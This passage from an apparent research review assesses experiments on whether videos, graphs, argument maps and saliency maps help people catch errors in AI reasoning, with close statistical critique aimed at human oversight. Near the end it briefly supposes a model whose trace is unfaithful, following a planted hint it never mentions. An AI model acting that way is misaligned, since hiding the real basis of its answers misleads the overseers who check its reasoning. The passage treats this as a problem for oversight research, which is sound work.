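Someone who rejected the video because an arrow seemed out of place counts as a success, whether the arrow came from the flawed reasoning or from a mistake in the code. Asking people where the error was would have helped to separate these cases, but Ku and colleagues report no such question. The difficulty of tracing a wrong arrow to its source therefore affects the experiment too, because only viewers who can say which step is false have clearly caught the reasoning error.

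No one saw the video first. If a study reversed the order, some participants might accept the flawed video and then reject the text, which would suggest that a change of format helps in either direction. Or they might reject the video immediately, which would be better evidence for video than the original result, because a second look at the reasoning couldn't explain it.

The result also depends on the choice of flaw. Nobody caught this one in the text, so the video had the most room to improve detection. A flaw that half the readers catch would leave less room, and some types of error, such as a false premise, should be no easier to see in a drawing. A test of one theorem can't show what share of errors video exposes.

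The rise in intuitiveness, from 3.3 to 3.9, has some of the same problems. People already knew the argument when they rated the video, which could make it feel easier to follow. The sample is small for this measure too. If the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the 95% interval for the average rise would run from just below zero to about 1.3. But the average rose while most viewers were deciding that the explanation was wrong, so they can't have used the intuitiveness scale simply to say how much they agreed.

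### How much weight the result can bear

The study still supports a modest conclusion. Of the fifteen people who accepted a flawed explanation in text, nine rejected it after watching a video of it. Some of the nine may have rejected it for a bad reason, but it would be surprising if all of them had. If even a few found the real flaw, they already knew enough to find it in the text and missed it because of how they read. A different presentation, or just more time, can help with that kind of miss, but it wouldn't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise the error.

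The maze experiments also give independent reason to think that the video itself contributed. They had proper comparison groups and many more participants, and in the largest mazes a drawn path reduced over-reliance while a written path did not. But a maze is much simpler than a theorem, and the drawn paths had no narration.

Nine people changed their minds after watching the video, but six accepted the flaw both when they read the explanation and when they watched it. For someone who oversees an AI system, those six matter as much as the nine. They make up 40% of the 15 people, with a 95% interval of 16% to 68%. Even if the video caused all nine changes, an organisation that relied on one person watching one video could expect to miss a substantial share of errors this subtle.

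No replication of the study seems to have appeared by December 2026. Researchers evaluated the newer video systems in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested learning, Thole and colleagues relied mainly on AI graders, and Liang and Liao asked one person which of two videos was better for teaching. The closest large experiment on error detection is by Zhou and colleagues, who compared ordinary written reasoning with interactive text, code and graphs among 125 people. It had no video group.

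Making the videos is no longer a serious obstacle to a replication. The minimum design needs 40, and a small model can now complete videos reliably. Someone who knows the subject would have to check all 40 for repaired or added errors, which would be most of the work.

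## Graphs and step-by-step displays compared with plain text

Graphs are easier to compare with text than videos are, because they have no narration or running time and a program can build them from the same written steps that other participants read. Researchers have therefore run larger experiments with graphs than with videos. In two of these experiments, people rejected more faulty reasoning with a graph than with text, but in one of the two, the graph made people worse at another kind of task. A third experiment used only text and varied how it laid out the reasoning.

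### One solution in four formats

Zhou and colleagues tested 125 undergraduates from two American universities on word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics. They prepared 500 solutions of four to seven steps and planted an error in 450 of them, 50 for each of the nine types described earlier. The other 50 were correct. Each student saw ten solutions in one randomly chosen format, nine with errors (one of each type) and one correct. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, typed the number of the faulty step.

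The comparison is fair only if every format contains the same reasoning, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each solution once. It tagged the facts from the problem, the steps in words, the formulas, the calculations, the intermediate results and the final answer. Another tag recorded which step was wrong. A model then put the tagged content into a fixed page template for each format.

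For example, in one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. Suppose the planted error is 48 ÷ 2 = 26.

| Format | How the faulty step would look |
|---|---|
| Plain text | A sentence saying that she sold half as many in May, so 48 ÷ 2 = 26 |
| Interactive text | The same sentence in its own block, with a colour for each quantity |
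| Interactive code | A line such as "may = april / 2", with 26 in a panel of current values |
| Interactive graph | Arrows from 48 and 2 to a box containing 26, with a little text underneath |

In all four formats, the student still has to halve 48 to see that 26 is wrong. The graph mainly saves the student from searching a paragraph for the numbers that belong together.

Unlike the plain text, the three interactive formats also put the problem next to the solution, listed the key values from the problem, and kept each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The interactive text and the graph revealed one step at a time, with buttons for going forwards and back.

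### A test in which nearly every solution was wrong

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text, both on verdicts and on finding the faulty step. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. The abstract also reports faster checking with the interactive formats, but no two formats differed significantly in checking time.

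The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were faulty. A student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

The graph group rejected more of the faulty solutions. It caught at least 84% of them, while the text group caught at most 82%, even if every text reader wrongly rejected the one sound solution. But the graph may only have made people more suspicious. Suppose 15% of the text group (about five people) and 32% of the graph group (about ten) rejected the sound solution. Both groups would then have a d′ of about 1.6, and their accuracy would still be 73.5% and 85.6%. The paper's appendix shows accuracy on the sound solutions only in a chart, with about 31 answers per format, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

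Zhou and colleagues defend giving each student nine faulty solutions and one sound one. A balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions per student, and they worried that tired students would check less carefully. However, they could have given each student five faulty and five sound solutions and rotated the types of error across students.

Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't help much with it. A student who rejects a solution on a hunch and picks one of its four to seven steps at random will be right at most a quarter of the time. Extra suspicion could therefore explain at most about 6 of the 19 percentage points between the graph and plain text, even on the assumptions most favourable to guessing. It is unclear whether the paper's percentages refer to all faulty solutions or only to those that students had rejected.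 If they refer only to rejected solutions, the gap is still roughly 17 points or more when measured over all faulty solutions. Some of the gap may exist simply because it is probably easier to name the right step when the screen shows one step at a time.

The paper also appears to contain a copying error. It gives the same overall test result for differences between formats (H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, finding the faulty step and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same H value to two decimal places. The result is especially implausible for time, because the averages differ by at most seven seconds while individual times vary by about 40. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, which still support the main finding. For finding the faulty step, the difference between the graph and plain text has p < 0.001.

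### What the graph itself added

The graph and the interactive text shared the side-by-side layout, the list of values, the colours and the stepping buttons, so comparing them is the best way to judge the effect of the drawing. The interactive text raised the share of faulty steps found by 13 points over plain text, and the graph raised it by another 6. On verdicts, the graph was 5 points ahead of the interactive text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came with the interactive text, which still presented the reasoning in sentences.

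The list of key values may matter more than it seems to, because students can use it to catch numbers miscopied from the problem, even without a graph.

If drawing the steps itself helps, it should help more with some errors than with others. A missing step, for instance, should leave a visible gap in the graph. Zhou and colleagues tested each of the nine error types separately and found no significant difference between formats. They take this, along with the interactive formats' general tendency to score higher, as a sign that the benefit extends across error types. But each format had only about 31 answers per type. With so few, even a difference as large as the overall one in verdicts between plain text and the graph would not be significant (p = 0.24), so the benefit could equally be concentrated in two or three types.

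Students' ratings roughly matched their performance. The graph scored highest for helping people understand the solution and find errors, and plain text scored lowest for satisfaction and future use. But the interactive text scored highest as a format students wanted for studying mathematics, and the code scored highest for engagement. Each student used only one format, so these ratings are not direct comparisons.

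The participants had all taken mathematics beyond high school and were checking problems written for children. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by saying that the study is about checking, and they compare the students to programmers reviewing someone else's code. Their defense is reasonable, but the choice limits what we can conclude about oversight from the result. These students could have worked out every answer themselves, so they probably missed most of the errors they did because their attention lapsed. A display that keeps people's attention on one step at a time should be good at preventing such lapses. It may help less when an overseer doesn't know whether the step is right.

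### Structure added in words

Lim and colleagues asked whether people check reasoning better when the text makes its structure explicit. They compared six formats, none of which is a drawing. They tried 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. These were split evenly among school mathematics, questions that combine facts from several passages, and puzzles in logic and symbols. The researchers then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions.

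For the error task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The table below shows the results, and its last column shows how many people chose each format as the most helpful overall. Five more people saw no difference. The shares of errors located were calculated for this report from the published counts and cover all faulty solutions, including those that readers accepted.

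| Format | Errors detected | Errors located | False alarms | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 58% | 13% | 3 |
| Simple chain of thought | 92% | 88% | 8% | 11 |
| Several chains and how far they agree | 93% | 65% | 13% | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 96% | 50% | 19% | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 92% | 73% | 21% | 11 |
| A general method, then its application | 96% | 44% | 17% | 7 |

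Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but find errors better with a simple chain of thought. The second claim holds for locating errors but not for detecting them. Readers detected more than nine in ten errors in every format, counting answers of "I cannot determine" as detections. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for false alarms, was about 2.8 for the simple chain and between 2.2 and 2.9 for the other formats, with the direct answer highest. Most of these figures come from about 25 answers each, so the differences in d′ mean very little.

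Readers located the error more often with the simple chain (21 of 24) than with a plan followed by a solution (12 of 24). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01 on Fisher's exact test, treating all answers as independent). The gap between the simple chain and the series of smaller questions could easily be due to chance. The differences in false alarms are also based on only a handful of answers.

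A plan may make an error harder to locate because the same operation appears in both the plan and the solution. If the plan says to find May's sales and the solution later finds them wrongly, a reader might blame either place. Readers also had trouble identifying the type of error, choosing correctly for only 43 of the 109 errors they located across all formats and none of the 12 they located with the plan.

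The preference for structure was weaker than the abstract suggests. A plan beat the simple chain by 13 votes to 11. People most often chose the series of smaller questions both as the format that made it easiest to see where the reasoning had gone wrong and as the one that best helped them evaluate a solution critically, even though it had the highest rate of false alarms.

This is also an imperfect test of presentation because GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, so the wording, length and level of detail changed along with the structure. The planted errors could not be identical either, and for the questions based on several passages, only two of the formats had planted errors. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may explain part of their results. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, started each comparison from one tagged solution.

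### Argument maps for two kinds of puzzle

*Graphionale* (2026) reports an experiment in which 204 people solved puzzles using a model's reasoning, shown either as text or as an argument map. An argument map is a graph whose boxes contain claims and whose arrows show which claims support or count against others. For a puzzle about when someone could have visited a park, some boxes would record where that person was at each hour. Arrows would lead from these to the times they rule out, and then to the one time left.

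The design is based on feedback from ten people who tried an early version. They complained that boxes full of sentences felt like "reading the text again", and that large graphs made them drag the view around. The final version therefore shows only a few keywords in each box, with the full sentence appearing when the user points at the box. Users can also open and close branches.

GPT-5.4 first built an argument map for each puzzle, and both the text and the graph came from that map. The text was organised with headings and bullet points, which the plain text in the mathematics experiment lacked, so this comparison was a harder test for the graph.

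About half the participants got verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The rest got visual puzzles about completing a grid of shapes. Everyone answered 15 questions. In five of them, the reasoning shown was faulty and led to a wrong answer. The next table shows how people's final answers differed between the graph and text. The two approximate figures were calculated for this report from the published coefficients.

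| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 14.4 points less often | About 11 points more often (not significant) |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | About 3 points more often (not significant) | 18.6 points more often |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |

In the verbal puzzles, the graph helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones, which looks more like better judgement than greater suspicion. People accepted wrong answers 19.9 points less often with the graph on hard questions, but there was no reliable difference on easy ones.

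The benefit also seems to depend on the viewer. The researchers used four questionnaire items to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the verbal puzzles, people in the upper half accepted wrong answers 19.5 points less often with the graph, while those in the lower half showed no reliable change. But across both kinds of puzzle, people with a higher need for cognition also rejected more right answers when they had the graph, so some of their advantage may have come from a general readiness to disagree.

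The visual puzzles showed the opposite result, on both easy and hard questions. This fits well with the researchers' explanation that an argument map suits reasoning made up of linked statements but not a task that requires looking at shapes. A person has to keep the grid in mind while reading boxes of abbreviated claims about it.

They also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, which made flawed reasoning more credible. The evidence for this is mixed. People spent less time on each visual puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 with text) and rated it as more helpful. But the clearest change was that they rejected more right answers. If the graph had mainly made the reasoning more credible, they should have accepted more of it, right or wrong. People may simply have failed to connect the boxes with the shapes and gone back to their own first answer.

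The type of error could also explain the contrast between the two tasks. In a separate set of faulty explanations, the researchers found that wrong inferences from true evidence were most common in the verbal puzzles, while false or invented evidence, such as a claim about a shape that did not match the picture, was most common in the visual ones. They chose the faulty items for the experiment to reflect this pattern. An arrow between two boxes draws attention to an inference, so a viewer can ask whether the second claim follows from the first. A false description of a picture looks as reasonable in a box as in a sentence, and the viewer has to look at the picture to catch it. This would explain why the graph failed to help with visual puzzles, but not why it did harm.

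In both tasks, people gave higher ratings to the less effective format. On seven-point scales, those given verbal puzzles rated the graph 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction and 0.72 lower for usability, while those given visual puzzles rated it 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.99 higher for engagement.

### Overviews of long reasoning traces

The solutions in the mathematics experiment had at most seven steps. Models often write much more than that, and readers may then struggle just to follow the reasoning. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, tested displays designed for this problem. They used three traces by DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its full reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and summarized each phase.

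Eighteen people each used the raw text and two interactive displays. One display filled the screen with a coloured block for each phase, and the other arranged the phases along a timeline. Both showed the summary of each phase from the start, and users could open a phase to see its smaller parts and then the original text. The researchers had also tried a node-and-arrow graph with four experts, but dropped it because lines crossed in dense traces, making the graph no easier to follow than the text read in order.

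People understood the traces better with the displays. Their summaries of the model's strategy, scored from 0 to 2, had a median of 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with the raw text. They also found the task easier with the timeline and reported a lower workload with the blocks. Seventeen of the 18 people preferred one of the displays to the raw text.

The displays' design almost guaranteed some of these gains. For example, one question asked what share of the trace the model had spent checking its work, which the displays showed directly. People using the displays had a median error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for people using the raw text.

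Neither the timeline nor the blocks made people better at judging the answer. Participants judged it correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks. The problems were easy (the question about Natalia's clips was one of them), so there was hardly any room for improvement, and Felder and colleagues do not report planting any errors in the reasoning. Participants noticed inefficiencies, such as a model that solved the problem early on and then checked it repeatedly, but this repetition isn't a reasoning error.

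One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Adding headings and a table of contents to the text might solve that problem. Felder and colleagues did not test a text version with the same phases and summaries, so their study can't show whether the spatial layout added anything.

*When the Chain Breaks* adds even more to the original text. Its tool, ReasonDiag, draws arcs between the steps of a trace and flags suspected errors. It checks factual claims against web sources and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. It also flags a step when the sources conflict or it finds none, leaving the user to decide. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, which the user has to dismiss. In interviews, 16 people found the tool useful for locating errors and their causes, but they were reacting to the flags as much as to the diagram.

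### Why the results differ

The experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the two that found an advantage for graphs, the reasoning linked quantities in a calculation or statements in a logic puzzle. A graph can show those links directly, but it can't directly show what a shape looks like, and words also describe it poorly. Cohen and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that people given written explanations of visual puzzles recovered from only about one AI error in six.

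Lim and colleagues' formats worked differently from graphs because they added structure through more text. A written plan gives the reader extra sentences to check, some of which repeat what comes later, while a graph can show the same structure with an arrow and fewer words. The poor results for plans are therefore not evidence against graphs, nor do the good results for graphs show that models should organise their text into plans.

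Interactivity may explain some of the displays' advantage over text. Every display that beat text in these experiments let people open, close or step through parts of the reasoning, and people couldn't do this with the text. Stepping through a solution may help because it slows people down and makes them look at each step, which a reader of plain text could do by covering the rest of the page. The *Graphionale* text had headings, so tidier organisation alone is unlikely to explain the graph's advantage on hard verbal puzzles, but opening branches and pointing at boxes could still have contributed.

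Testing a graph without controls would help separate these influences, since Zhou and colleagues tested only plain text, interactive text and an interactive graph. If the static graph did about as well as the interactive one, most of the benefit would come from the drawing. If it did no better than plain text, developers could get the same benefit by adding stepping buttons, colours and a list of values to written reasoning, which would be much simpler than drawing it.

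For visual puzzles, participants who had used the graph asked for highlights on the original shapes and colours to help them follow one feature across the grid. More than a quarter of those who had read text also asked for marks on the picture. They wanted to see which parts each claim was about so they could check it by looking.

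## Pictures of the evidence a model used

In the *Graphionale* experiment, people working on visual puzzles asked for marks on the shapes themselves. A saliency map also puts marks on the input, but they show what influenced the model's output. It could therefore reveal that the model based its answer on the wrong part of the input, an error that never appears in a graph of the written steps. The model may make this error and still answer correctly. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on cows in fields but fail on a cow on a beach.

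### How saliency maps work

One way to make a saliency map is to hide parts of the image and see what changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method of this type, called LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*

1. A program divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image with different patches blanked out, runs the model on each copy and records the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
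3. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, so each patch gets a weight.
4. It shows the viewer the patches with the largest weights.

Other methods use signals from inside the model. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used integrated gradients, which measure how strongly the output F responds to each pixel as a blank image b gradually turns into the real image x:

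score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x

The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and the blank image. Take a toy model with two pixels, p and q, which are both 0 in the blank image and 1 in the real one. If the output is 3p + 2q, the scores are 3 and 2. If the output is p × q, it stays at 0 unless both pixels are 1, and each pixel scores ½. If the output is the average of p and q, either pixel can raise it alone, but each still scores ½. The last two models get identical maps because a map shows how much each pixel mattered but not how the model combined them.

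Viewers normally read bright or red areas as important, which can easily mislead them. Chu and colleagues dropped the plus and minus signs in their maps, so a wrinkle that raised the model's estimate of someone's age looks the same as one that lowered it. They also rescaled the colours separately for each image, so every map has bright spots, even if nothing in the image had much influence.

### The wolf in the snow

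Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Its 20 training photographs showed every wolf in snow and no husky in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate machine learning course. Eight of the decisions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

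The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

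This became a famous example of a picture exposing a flaw in a model, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The snow was easy to see and clearly had nothing to do with the animal. The students had probably been taught that classifiers learn shortcuts, and nearly half suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The study had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds just from looking again. They also never saw a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have made them distrust that too.

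In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the viewer does not know what the spurious signal is. They planted artificial signals in training images so that they could be sure the models relied on them, then tested whether saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal this reliance. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes pointed to a planted signal when the model did not rely on it.

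A blur is hard to show on a map because it has no particular location. If the map highlights the edge of a dog, the viewer may conclude that the model recognised the dog's shape, when it was responding to the contrast between a sharp dog and a blurred background. Snow is easier to show because anyone can name it as soon as the map highlights it.

### Random maps and age guesses

Chu and colleagues tested whether a bad map would make people wary. In a randomised trial, 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a model's guess, and some also saw a saliency map. One group saw real maps of the model's evidence, which was mostly around the eyes and on lines in the face. Another saw maps from a different model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter for older people, so these maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group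 saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and map from the flawed model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from a robot character called Pat | 8.0 | – |

The model's guess improved people's accuracy, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The bad maps also didn't significantly reduce trust, measured as the distance between a person's guess and the model's. Pat, which included no explanation, did as well as the real maps.

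The most worrying result is that participants, on average, rated the random maps above the middle of the scale for being easy to understand and reasonable. One participant who saw them did write that "it looked like the model was picking inaccurate locations".

Two features of the trial weaken its conclusion slightly. First, all the guesses came from the same fairly good model, so people lost nothing by ignoring a bad map. Several said they kept using the model because its ages sounded about right, which is sensible when they can judge a face themselves. Second, the trial had a good chance of detecting a one-year difference, but the range of uncertainty for trust was wide enough that random maps could have pushed people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's.

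The wolf study and the age trial also asked people different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues' students judged whether a classifier would work in the real world, and its reliance on snow was a good reason to think it wouldn't. Chu and colleagues' participants only decided how far to follow each guess. A map showing that a model used the wrong evidence is more informative for deciding whether to adopt the model than for using it on a single case.

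### Guessing whether the system was right

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) provided the first direct evidence for adding pictures to text. They built a system that answers questions about photographs, gives a one-sentence reason and highlights the relevant part of the image. In their test, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly. Half of its answers were right, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

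| Shown to the person | Questions about photographs | Naming the activity in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and highlighted region | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The picture seems to add 4 to 8.5 points. However, the sentences without highlights came from a different version of the system, and human raters separately judged that version's sentences to be worse. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 judgements for each. If so, neither gain from the picture is statistically significant.

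A bigger problem for oversight is that the participants saw the correct answer but not the system's. If the sentence described a person using a vacuum cleaner and the correct activity was something else, they could tell that the system had gone wrong. An overseer usually knows what the system answered but not what is correct.

### Chest X-rays with words, maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative comparison of text and saliency maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four formats: the suggestion alone, with a written reason,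 with a saliency map, or with both.

The researchers told participants that each format came from a different AI, although the same image classifier made all the suggestions. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from whether the suggestion was right, because the AI could suggest the wrong disease and still describe the X-ray accurately.

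Accuracy averaged over all cases did not differ significantly between the four formats, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones.

| Case | Accuracy with text, compared with a map | Accuracy with text, compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | 6.2 points lower | 7.3 points lower |
| Right suggestion with a poor explanation | 6.6 points higher | 5.7 points higher |

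Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations lead to over-reliance. Their figures support this, but people given text were also more likely to agree with the AI in general, accepting 67.3% of its suggestions compared with an average of 63.8% in the other formats. This made them less accurate when the AI was wrong and somewhat more accurate when it was right. In signal detection terms, text mostly raised the threshold for calling a suggestion wrong. That is still a serious drawback in a hospital where a missed AI error does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

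Text explanations were most dangerous when they were fairly accurate but the AI's suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs of the lungs, and highly rated explanations misled people into agreeing.

The result in favour of visual explanations applies to what the paper calls insightful explanations, which are accurate when the AI's suggestion is right and poor when it is wrong. Their quality is therefore a correct clue to whether the AI is right. For these explanations, the researchers' statistical model estimates accuracy at 76.5% with text alone. The reported differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a map alone and 84% with both text and map. Adding the map to the text therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points, while the map alone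 was only about 2 points better than no explanation.

A doctor can't know in advance whether an explanation is insightful. When a good explanation accompanied a wrong answer, or a poor one accompanied a right answer, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 with both, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Whether the combination helps in practice depends on how often poor explanations accompany wrong answers. They did so fairly often in this study, but the overall gain was still too small to detect. Making every explanation more accurate wouldn't necessarily help, because accurate explanations made wrong suggestions more convincing.

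Text and a map may work better together because the text gives the reader a claim to check and the map shows where to look. A bird-watcher quoted in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) described this kind of check, and would not believe an AI that mentioned red feathers if the photo had none. A map alone gives the reader no such claim. The maps in the X-ray study were also coarse, because they came from a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell covered about 2% of the image.

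But more information doesn't always help. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), people listened to voices and judged the speaker's emotion with an AI's help. They thought it was helpful to get saliency, a comparison clip and a list of vocal cues together, but the combination did not improve their decisions.

In the X-ray study, participants' order of preference was almost the reverse of the order of safety. On average, they ranked text first and maps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. These doubts may have made them less likely to accept its errors when it showed maps.

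### Birds, photographs and verbal thinkers

A picture can also mislead by looking consistent. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had 136 people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI's explanation either described the bird's features in words or showed the three most similar photographs from its training data. Like saliency maps, these photographs show evidence behind the suggestion. The researchers counted a set of photographs as correct if all three showed the species the AI had named.

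Among the 83 participants who did well on a bird quiz, wrong AI suggestions were most harmful when the photographs matched them. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly suggested, compared with 57% when the photographs didn't fit the suggestion. The pattern did not appear with written explanations.

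Spitzer and colleagues conclude that photographs can be more deceptive than text, but this result is partly due to their design. Each person saw three cases of every combination of right or wrong suggestion and correct or incorrect explanation, so the explanation gave no clue to whether the AI was right. Anyone who paid attention to it would be misled about as often as helped. An "incorrect" set of photographs could also be useful. For one Tennessee warbler, the AI suggested an orange-crowned warbler but showed three Tennessee warblers, which would point an expert to the right answer.

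Among the 53 less experienced participants, incorrect photographs lowered accuracy more than incorrect text did. Their accuracy was about 49% with correct explanations of either kind, but fell to 42.9% with incorrect text and 36.7% with incorrect photographs.

The study also asked participants whether they preferred to think in words or in images. More verbal people did better with text, and less verbal people did better with photographs (p = 0.044). Spitzer and colleagues suggest adapting explanations to the user's style, but this is premature because they tested 18 hypotheses, and a p-value like this could easily turn up by chance among so many. Verbal thinkers also suffered most from incorrect explanations in both formats, so matching the format to the person might not protect them.

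*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that in an experiment on recognising architectural styles, incorrect text explanations made people worse at the task even after the AI's help had ended. A viewer who accepts a faulty explanation may therefore learn the wrong way to check the next one.

### Highlights on a written passage

Saliency maps can also mark words. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people, in nine groups of about 15, to judge answers to questions about short passages. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers. Some groups saw the passage with words highlighted by one of two algorithms or by people, and others saw a written explanation.

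| Format | Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | None | 79.2% |
| Highlights | Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Highlights | Conservative LRP, another algorithm | 72.5% |
| Highlights | Words chosen by people | 71.9% |
| Highlights | The AI's answer only | 71.7% |
| Text | None | 72.5% |
| Text | Written by people | 76.7% |
| Text | Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Text | Extract from the passage | 67.5% |

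None of the differences within either format is significant, and people did about as well with no explanation as with the best one. The two formats used different questions, so the table can't show whether highlights work better than text. The groups were too small to detect a modest benefit, but a meta-analysis that Pafla and colleagues cite also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to AI advice.

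Across all groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Highlights can mislead readers, as in one passage about Genghis Khan. The question was what title he received after his death, and the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights included the words "posthumously declared", which match the question well, but the correct title, Khagan, appears earlier in the passage. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words finds support for the wrong answer and may never read the sentence that refutes it.

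Participants who saw highlights from integrated gradients rated them the least helpful and spent more time on the answers, but were the most accurate group. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the scattered highlights made participants read the passage more carefully, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI less also performed better (a correlation of −0.38), but half of the AI's answers were wrong, so distrust was bound to help.

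*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compared spoken explanations with explanations that people read on a screen. The preprint, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), reports experiments with over 500 people, who were given a passage of evidence, a single sentence from it or a summary written by a person. Both spoken and written explanations helped people but could also mislead them into accepting wrong answers. The "visual" explanations were text, so the study doesn't compare words with pictures. It is still relevant to narrated video, because the voice-over can persuade people of a wrong answer whatever the animation shows.

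### Which findings apply to multi-step reasoning

Most of the results on accuracy don't apply directly to diagrams or graphs of a model's reasoning, because a saliency map doesn't show reasoning steps. In the triangle example, a map might highlight the 5 and the 12 in the question whether the model wrote 13 or 16. The weak results for maps are therefore little reason to doubt diagrams or graphs.

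The studies also scored people by a standard that doesn't suit the search for reasoning errors. Kayser and colleagues counted it as an error if a doctor rejected a correct diagnosis because the explanation was full of mistakes, but someone looking for reasoning errors would be right to reject that explanation. If rejecting a flawed explanation counts as correct, visual explanations look better than they did in the original analyses. In the X-ray study, the quality of the explanation affected decisions more with maps than with text. In the bird study, a measure of how much the explanation's correctness changed people's reliance on the AI was 0.32 with photographs and 0.11 with text for experts, and 0.26 and 0.06 for non-experts. People seem to respond more to the quality of visual explanations than to the quality of text. This evidence is indirect, because Kayser and colleagues asked how useful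 the explanation for each X-ray was, not whether it contained a mistake.

Accurate explanations for wrong answers are a danger in reasoning traces too, where a series of true statements may not support the conclusion. People reading text often failed to notice missing steps, and a map of the evidence wouldn't help them, because each piece of evidence would be genuine.

Saliency maps might add the most when a trace is unfaithful. If a model follows a false hint planted in a geometry problem but never mentions it, a graph of its written argument would also omit the hint, while a map of the problem's words might highlight it. None of these experiments tested this. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that such a map would work best when the viewer already knows a hint could be there.

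## How pictures and video can hide an error or make it convincing

In the bird study, photographs that matched a wrong answer made experts more likely to accept it. Drawings and videos of an argument can also make a wrong conclusion look right, sometimes when a few lines of arithmetic would show the error.

### A triangle with a missing square

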